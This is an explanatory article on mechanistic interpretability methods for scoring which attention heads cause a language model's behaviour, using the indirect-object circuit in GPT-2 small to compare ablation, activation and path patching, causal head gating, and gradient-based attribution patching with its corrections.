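# Metrics for finding the attention heads that cause a language model's behaviour

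## What does it mean for an attention head to cause a behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. These are small units that run in parallel and carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. They often begin by choosing one behaviour, scoring every attention head for its contribution, and studying the highest-scoring heads more closely. Whether a high score shows that a head causes the behaviour depends on what the head computes and on which of several meanings of "cause" the score measures.

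### How a transformer predicts a token

The model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a vector that encodes the token and its position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Every token position has its own running vector, and the model's layers work on it in turn. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, itself a small network). Each head and each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so that at any position the last layer leaves a plain sum:

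$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, and $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and the MLP blocks at that position. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, so 144 of the terms come from heads. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can replace one head's term and rerun everything after it. The model also rescales the vector before each component uses it, so separating the terms' effects is slightly harder than the equation suggests.

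An MLP block applies the same function at each position separately (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Only attention heads move information between positions. When the right next word depends on a name ten tokens back, at least one head has to move information about that name forward.

What a head reads depends on its attention pattern. At the current position $t$ the head computes a vector called a query, and at every position $s$ up to and including $t$ a vector called a key. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights $A_{t,s}$ that add up to one. What the head writes depends on two other matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from the residual stream at each position, the head averages these extracts by their weights, and the output projection $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream:

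$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies. An attention pattern therefore shows at most where the head reads, and even that is easy to misinterpret. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens software library, points out that by the middle layers the residual stream at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence, so a head that attends to the full stop may be fetching that summary.

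At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities. In the tutorial, GPT-2 small receives an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary have gone to a store together, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The logit for "Mary" is 18.09, which corresponds to a probability of 70%, and the logit for "John" is 15.35, which corresponds to 4.5%.

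### The indirect object task

That sentence is an instance of indirect object identification (IOI), the most closely studied task in this literature. The standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, and Mary, the indirect object, occurs once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and asked which parts of GPT-2 small complete them.

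Their main measure was the logit difference: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the logit difference. The measure also leaves out much of what the model must do besides choosing between the names, such as predicting that a name should come next rather than "the" or "them". Components that only do this other work should therefore have little effect on the logit difference. This helps when looking for the components that choose between the names, but a small effect doesn't mean that a component is unimportant to the rest of the task.

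### The circuit in GPT-2 small

We can draw a model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the information flow between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an IOI circuit of 26 heads, 18% of the model's 144. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to |
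|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
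| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | the final "to" | varies by head |

Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John", by two routes. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads use an indirect route. A previous-token head has already added to the word "went" the information that "John" came before it, and an induction head at the second "John" matches on that information and attends to "went". Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences, so finding them here was a surprise. Both routes add the same kind of information to the residual stream, namely that the name has occurred before and where.

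S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) copy the message to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". The message carries two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by feeding in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, and found that position had the larger effect. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed.

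Name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed names through the heads' value and output matrices and counted how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. Negative name movers attend to the same name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guess that this makes the model less confident, which limits the penalty when it is wrong. Backup name movers largely take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled.

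The list covers only heads, and the experiments that produced it left every MLP block running. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all eleven together took the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The 26 heads therefore move the information in this task, but they do not perform the task alone. Wang and colleagues also reported that the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness.

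### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible claims into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest level covers associations, where two quantities vary together. The second covers interventions, where changing one thing changes another, and the third covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next level up.

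Correlation is the weakest evidence that a head causes a behaviour. In the IOI circuit, the more a name mover head attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This is a good clue to what the head does, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which removing heads with prominent attention patterns caused almost no loss of performance, while some inconspicuous heads proved critical.

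A head or set of heads is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. For example, when all heads outside the circuit are ablated, the logit difference is about 3.1, but it falls to 0.24 when the four S-inhibition heads are ablated as well.

A set of heads is sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is disabled. The 26 heads meet this standard fairly well. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with uninformative averages, 87% of the original logit difference remained.

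A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and sufficient without being necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C gives the right answer only if both A and B supply correct inputs. Breaking A breaks the answer, so A is necessary. But if both A and B are broken, repairing A alone doesn't restore the answer, so A is not sufficient. In the second circuit, C needs only one correct input. Repairing A is then enough to restore the answer, so A is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because B still supplies a correct input when only A is broken.

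GPT-2 small contains something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Whether a head is necessary always depends on what else remains in the model, so by a strict test of necessity the name movers hardly matter, even though they write most strongly in favour of "Mary" on an ordinary run.

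Tests of sufficiency can mislead in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output in an otherwise corrupted run brings the answer back. But that output depends on the head, because the neuron produced it on a run where the head was working, so the result doesn't show that the head is dispensable.

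### Direct and total effect

A head can change a model's answer directly, by writing to the output, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the terms for this distinction from statistics and applied them to language models. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug's total effect includes the aspirin's contribution, while its direct effect is the effect it would have if aspirin-taking stayed the same. Nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the treatment.

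Vig and colleagues cast heads and neurons in the role of the aspirin, as intermediaries between the input text and the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply the same definitions to a change in a component itself. Let $y$ be the measure of behaviour on a prompt, and let $z$ be a component's normal output, which the researcher replaces with $z'$:

$$\text{total effect} = y(z \to z') - y$$

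$$\text{direct effect} = y(z \to z',\ \text{all other components held at their normal values}) - y$$

For the total effect, the change spreads through every later layer. For the direct effect, it reaches only the final sum.

In the IOI circuit, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 have large direct effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these heads send straight to the output with values from sentences about three unrelated names, the logit difference fell sharply. (Their definition of "direct" is a little looser than the one above: it lets the change pass through MLP blocks on the way, though not through other heads.)

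The induction head 5.5 is an example of a head with a total effect but no direct one. It acts at the second "John", but the model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the final "to", so the head can affect the answer only if a later head moves its information there. In the TransformerLens tutorial, 5.5 stands out when the measurement lets its effect spread through the model. When the tutorial measures direct contributions, late heads stand out instead, chiefly 9.6 and 9.9 on the positive side and 10.7 and 11.10 on the negative. McGrath and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which components at the end of a circuit have high direct effects and components inside it have high indirect ones. A researcher who ranks heads by direct effect alone will find the name movers but miss the components that determine which name they move.

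### Why researchers rank heads, and what a ranking leaves open

Researchers usually test heads one at a time, give each a score, and rank them, because there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads. Current models have many more heads.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) notes that "a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top". The study scored heads by how much removing each one weakened a model's decisions in patients' notes. As a check, it ran the same procedure at points in the notes where there was nothing to decide. Even after a standard correction for multiple testing, the procedure classified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one, which together make up over a third of the heads. The study therefore discounts heads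 that matter everywhere before ranking the rest.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) proposes a standard that a score must meet before it supports a causal claim. Removing the head should have a larger effect than removing matched control heads, on data that was not used to choose the head. On a simple copying task, five of 144 heads met this standard. It was much less certain that they were important for that task in particular, so even a replicated causal effect can leave a head's function unclear.

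Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a change in output after replacing a head shows that the head is the mechanism only under further assumptions. They list three for experiments of this kind: the components under study account for all the causal routes, the intervention does not activate dormant parallel routes, and the measure of behaviour captures the property of interest. Removing the name movers violates the second assumption, because it activates the backup name movers, which are a dormant parallel route. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited, including the IOI paper, had a section stating its assumptions, though ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the omission is.

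The choice of prompts also matters, because an intervention that compares two prompts can detect only what differs between them. Replacing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to" changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John", but the next word should be a name in both versions. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the comparison will miss components that the change does not affect. A head that signals that a name comes next could therefore be essential for completing the sentence and still score close to zero.

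## How are heads scored by intervening on them?

To score a head by intervention, a researcher measures the total effect of replacing its output on each of $N$ prompts and takes the average. This average is the head's effect size:

$$E(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i(h_i \to \tilde{h}_i) - y_i\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the measure of behaviour on prompt $i$, $h_i$ is the head's normal output on that prompt, and $\tilde{h}_i$ is the replacement. A negative value means the model did worse without the head's normal output, so the head was helping. For IOI, $y$ is usually the logit difference. Accuracy is a poorer choice because it doesn't change until the wrong name's logit exceeds the right name's.

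Some heads, such as the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely, so researchers often rank heads by the size of the effect and ignore its sign. The ranking can depend on whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. A head that adds one logit on half of the prompts and subtracts one on the other half has an average effect of zero but an average absolute effect of one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's true effect by averaging before taking the absolute value. They point out that this gives a low score to components that matter on only a few prompts, and found some that responded to just one name in IOI.

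### Choosing the replacement

The formula leaves open what the replacement should be, and the choice affects both the number and its meaning.

Zero ablation measures the effect of replacing the head's output with zeros. This removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Later components were trained with that constant part present, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, warns that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction, and recommends it only when no suitable second prompt is available.

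Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across the set and removes the part that varies, so the result depends on the prompts chosen. If they are all IOI sentences, the average still contains the signal that a name comes next, so mean ablation does not measure the head's contribution to that signal. Comparing two IOI prompts does not measure it either.

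Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. Unlike an average, the replacement is a value the head actually produces, but it brings in information about the other prompt, such as its names. If the rest of the model were linear, the average effect over many random draws would equal the effect of mean ablation, so any gap between the two comes from nonlinear steps later in the model.

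An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a head writes directly to the output and adds 2.0 to the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model's full logit difference on this prompt is 3.5. The head's average contribution over the whole dataset is 0.5. On a paired prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", it contributes −2.0.

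| Replacement | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Output on the paired prompt | −2.0 | −0.5 | −4.0 |

Each effect is correct for its own replacement. Only the last replacement makes the model prefer "John", and half of its effect comes from evidence for "John" that was not in the original sentence.

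Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two halves deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the head supplied. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make later components treat the prompt as a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should capture deletion alone, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

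$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\text{loss}\big(M(x;\, h \to a),\ M(x)\big)\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, and $M(x; h \to a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$. The effect of this optimal ablation can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. A resampled value is independent of the current prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The optimal constant deletes just as much information about the prompt, so any extra loss under the other methods must be spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

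Li and Janson tested the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, scoring both heads and MLP blocks. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. On this evidence, most of what the usual methods measure is spoofing. The methods also rank the components differently, which wouldn't happen if spoofing inflated every score equally. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one based on matched prompts that contained other names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Because the comparison ranking also comes from an intervention, these correlations measure how well the methods agree, not whether they find the heads that do the task.

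A recent experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B shows how such disagreement can affect a conclusion. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the residual stream as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the head responsible for it, the experimenter ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time.

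| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation identifies head 12.3 as the feature's driver. Under mean ablation, 12.2 has the largest effect, but ablating it raises the feature, so no head looks like the source. This may be because 12.3 writes nearly the same thing on every prompt and the feature depends on that constant contribution, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. If so, 12.3 supports the feature but doesn't carry the information that a word has been repeated. These effect sizes come from one run on one layer. The two methods sometimes agree, as when ablating 12.6 lowered a second feature by about 30% under both.

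### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a matched prompt. The researcher writes a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt that differs in one relevant detail. Patching therefore isolates the processes that depend on that detail.

Noising copies a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost, which tests whether the head's normal output is necessary. Denoising copies the clean output into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns, which tests whether that output is sufficient. In the invented example, noising lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to −0.5. If the corrupted run starts at −3.5, denoising raises the difference to 0.5. The two effects are the same size only because this head adds directly to the output. When a later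 component needs several inputs at once, or needs only one of them, noising and denoising can rank heads differently.

Researchers often express a denoising effect as a share of the gap between the two runs. Here the head restores 4.0 of 7.0 logits, or 57%. That figure is partly misleading when the two prompts have opposite answers. Just setting the head's output to zero in the corrupted run would raise the logit difference from −3.5 to −1.5, or 29% of the gap, without supplying any information about "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids this by changing the second "John" in the corrupted prompt to a third name, such as "Sally", so that "John" and "Mary" become about equally likely. The logit difference in the corrupted run then starts near zero, and a head can raise it only by supplying evidence for "Mary".

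Patching needs a pair of prompts that line up token by token, because the researcher copies outputs position by position. Such a pair is easy to make by swapping names in a template. Li and Janson note that for broader behaviours, a suitable pair may be hard or impossible to construct, and each new task needs its own design.

### Patching a single connection

Ablation and activation patching change what a head sends to every later component. Path patching changes what it sends to just one. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To patch the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the researcher swaps one term in that sum:

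$$\text{input}_v \;\to\; \text{input}_v - z_u + z'_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the other prompt. All other components still receive $z_u$. Wang and colleagues measured the name movers' direct effects this way, with the model's output as $v$. The same method can show that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries and not on their values, which a score for the whole head can't show.

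Patching single paths can also show where an input is used. In the imagined model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head and a later neuron, noising the word "Peace" breaks the answer but doesn't show whether the head, the neuron or both depend on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that denoising two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the answer. When noising, the researcher has to leave three paths clean to preserve the answer, and these make up the whole circuit. Denoising finds a cross-section that carries all the necessary information, so it can identify fewer connections than noising for the same mechanism.

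This level of detail requires many more experiments. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

### Causal head gating

The methods so far change one head or connection at a time, and patching also requires paired prompts. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all heads together on ordinary text. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the target texts $t$ as well as possible. The function to minimise is

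$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,t)} \log P(t \mid x; G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the texts. Minimising it raises the gates of heads that help prediction and lowers the gates of heads that hurt it. If a head makes no difference, this term doesn't move its gate, so the gate would stay where it started and the head could look important by accident. The second term prevents this by adding a weak pressure on every gate. In this term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't dominate. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without this pressure, then fit them twice more from the resulting values, once with a positive $\lambda$, which favours open gates and gives $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which favours closed gates and gives $G^-$.

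| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close, and an interfering head stays closed even under pressure to open. An irrelevant head opens or closes depending on the pressure. For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.10$ scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

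Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. To check the scores, they switched heads off in order of score. Switching off the top facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads had little effect.

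The roles were much less stable from seed to seed. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads had a facilitation or interference score of at least 0.5 in at least one seed, but few did in every seed. On syntax, at most 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten seeds. On commonsense questions, between 3.0% and 4.5% were in three of the models, and 18.7% were in the largest. Mathematics was the exception, with 18.3% to 38.3% of heads facilitating in every seed. Almost no head interfered in every seed on any task.

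Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The gap between the share of heads that are facilitating in at least one seed and the share that are facilitating in every seed partly reflects the number of seeds, because adding seeds raises the first figure and lowers the second. In a typical syntax run, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating. If each run had picked that quarter at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and almost none in all ten. The actual figures for syntax were 68% to 73% and around 1%. The heads are therefore more consistent than chance, but a single fit is a weak basis for ranking them.

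Nam and colleagues tested whether gating agrees with patching by using heads that patching had identified in earlier work on in-context learning and abstract rules. These heads had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Each head was given its highest score over 10 or 20 fits, so a head could score high even if it appeared in only one sufficient set. Patching still gives more information about a head's function, because a well-designed pair of prompts specifies what the head responds to, whereas a high gate shows only that the head helps to predict the text.

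A contrastive version of the method recovers some of that detail by fitting one set of gates to preserve one form of a task and destroy another. One set preserved the ability to infer a task from examples and removed the ability to follow a written instruction. On forming plurals, a task held out from the fitting, it reduced accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. Gates fitted for the reverse, to preserve instruction-following, still cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21% on the same task, which suggests that the two abilities share some heads.

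### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every head on every prompt. Attribution patching, proposed by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that the effect of changing a head's output is roughly proportional to the size of the change, which is true if the change is small enough.

Let $h$ be the head's output on the clean prompt, $h'$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\delta = h' - h$ the difference. The exact effect of patching is $\Delta = y(h + \delta) - y(h)$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value splits this into parts:

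$$\Delta = \nabla y \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

The gradient $\nabla y$ shows how fast the measure changes as each number in the head's output changes. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the Hessian, shows how fast the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (h' - h) \cdot \nabla y$$

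The method saves computation because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every head in a single backward pass. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the values of $h$ and $h'$. After these three passes, the researcher can estimate the effect of patching each head by multiplying two vectors. The method works equally well for connections, using the gradient at the receiving component's input, and is then called edge attribution patching (EAP).

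### Why saturation makes the estimate fail

The estimate is good when the measure changes at a steady rate between the clean and corrupted values. Attention often doesn't meet this condition. The softmax function turns a head's matching scores into attention weights, and once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score make almost no difference. The head is then saturated, and the gradient is close to zero even if a large change in the score would redirect the attention completely.

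Suppose an earlier head affects the answer by changing how strongly a name mover attends to "Mary". The name mover's weight on "Mary" is $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the score for "Mary" relative to the alternatives, and full attention contributes 4 logits. On the clean prompt $s = 5$, so the weight is 0.993. Patching the earlier head lowers $s$ to −1 and the weight to 0.269, which removes 2.90 logits. Attribution patching predicts a loss of only 0.16 logits, because it multiplies the slope of $\sigma$ at $s = 5$, which is 0.0066, by the change of −6 and by 4.

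In the opposite direction, from −1 to 5, the gradient estimate is too high instead of too low. The slope at $s = -1$ is 0.197, which gives an estimated gain of 4.72 logits, but the true gain is again 2.90. Gradient estimates can therefore differ between noising and denoising even where the exact effects match.

Kramár and colleagues found many such failures in Pythia-12B. The estimate most often missed the queries and keys of attention heads, which feed straight into the softmax. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key has changed and uses the gradient only from there on, which would give the right answer in the example. This fix applies when a researcher scores a query or key itself, but an estimate for an earlier head's whole output still has to pass through the softmax of every later head that reads that output.

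AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later components, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is about zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect in the estimate. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Cancellation depends heavily on the individual prompt, so this step matters less when the researcher averages over many prompts.

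### Integrated gradients and the second-order correction

A gradient at one point can't detect a slope that begins further along. Hanna and colleagues deal with this by combining EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v\, y\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

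Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of the receiving component. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts, and Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ is enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain EAP scores, although circuits from exact patching sometimes did better than both.

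Blending the prompts changes all components together, so an EAP-IG score includes some of their interactions and doesn't quite estimate the effect of changing one head alone. A researcher can instead blend the output of a single head and hold the others at their clean values. With enough steps, this gives the exact patching effect, but the researcher has to repeat the procedure for each head.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, restore the second term of the Taylor expansion:

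$$\hat{\Delta}_{2} = \nabla y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Computing the full matrix $H$ is impractical for a large model, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with a second backward pass that differentiates the gradient. The corrected estimate can still be far off if $\delta$ is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into $K$ smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

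In the name mover example, the methods give these results:

| Method | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −2.90 |
| Attribution patching | −0.16 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.63 |
| Integrated gradients on $s$, five steps | −2.39 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −2.98 |

A single correction helps little here because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point and also bends very little there.

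Zhang and Wang tested models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 18.1% for attribution patching, 12.0% with the one-step correction and 3.0% with five steps. On IOI in the larger Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. On factual questions, the error remained high for every method. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 51.7% without correction and 40.7% with five steps.

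They also traced most of the error to the curvature of the whole network after the head. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component itself therefore can't remove most of the error.

For a ranking, the order of the heads matters more than the error in each score. Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and exact orders with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair of heads is in the right order and 0 if half the pairs are. For plain attribution patching, $\tau$ ranged from 0.35, on IOI in Pythia-410M, to 0.72, on factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the right order. The correction barely changed these figures. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, $\tau$ went from 0.568 to 0.567. Much of the disagreement is probably among heads with tiny effects,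 whose order matters little.

The correction makes more difference to individual heads near the top of the ranking. Head 4.11 is a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, although Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head. Its true effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, making it the only head in the true top 20 that the method left out of its own top 20. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. An early head like this one is prone to saturation because it influences the answer only through the attention of later heads.

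To detect such cases without exact patching, Zhang and Wang compare the size of the second-order term with the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\, \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A value near or above 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate. For 4.11 it was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the scores with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the scores it flagged had errors that large. Computing $\tilde{R}$ requires the same product as the one-step correction, so a researcher who has it for every head has already done the computation for that correction. $\tilde{R}$ is more useful for deciding which heads need a multi-step correction or an exact measurement.

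### Screening with estimates, verifying with interventions

The methods differ greatly in cost. The table gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Passes needed | For GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every head | one forward per head, plus two to record outputs | 146 forward |
| Attribution patching | two forward and one backward for all heads | 2 forward, 1 backward |
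| AtP* | as above, plus up to two forward passes' worth of work and one backward per layer | 12 extra backward |
| EAP-IG, five steps | five forward and five backward, plus recording | the same |
| Integrated gradients for each head, ten steps | ten forward and ten backward per head | 1,440 forward, 1,440 backward |

Zhang and Wang report that, on GPT-2 small, the one-step second-order correction takes about 2.8 times as long to run as attribution patching. This figure assumes that the researcher computes the product with $H$ once for all heads. That shared product also includes terms for pairs of heads changing together, so it only approximates the correction for each head alone.

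Exact patching is fast enough to rank the heads in GPT-2 small, so there is little reason to estimate its results instead. Estimates become more useful with larger models, longer prompts and smaller components. Computing integrated gradients for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to patch individually.

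They recommend screening components with attribution patching and verifying the leading ones with exact patching. The researcher ranks the components by estimated effect, then works down the list and measures each true effect. This exposes false positives, whose true effects turn out to be small, but misses false negatives that rank too low to be checked. In GPT-2 small, verifying the top 20 heads would have missed head 4.11, while verifying the top 30 would have found it.

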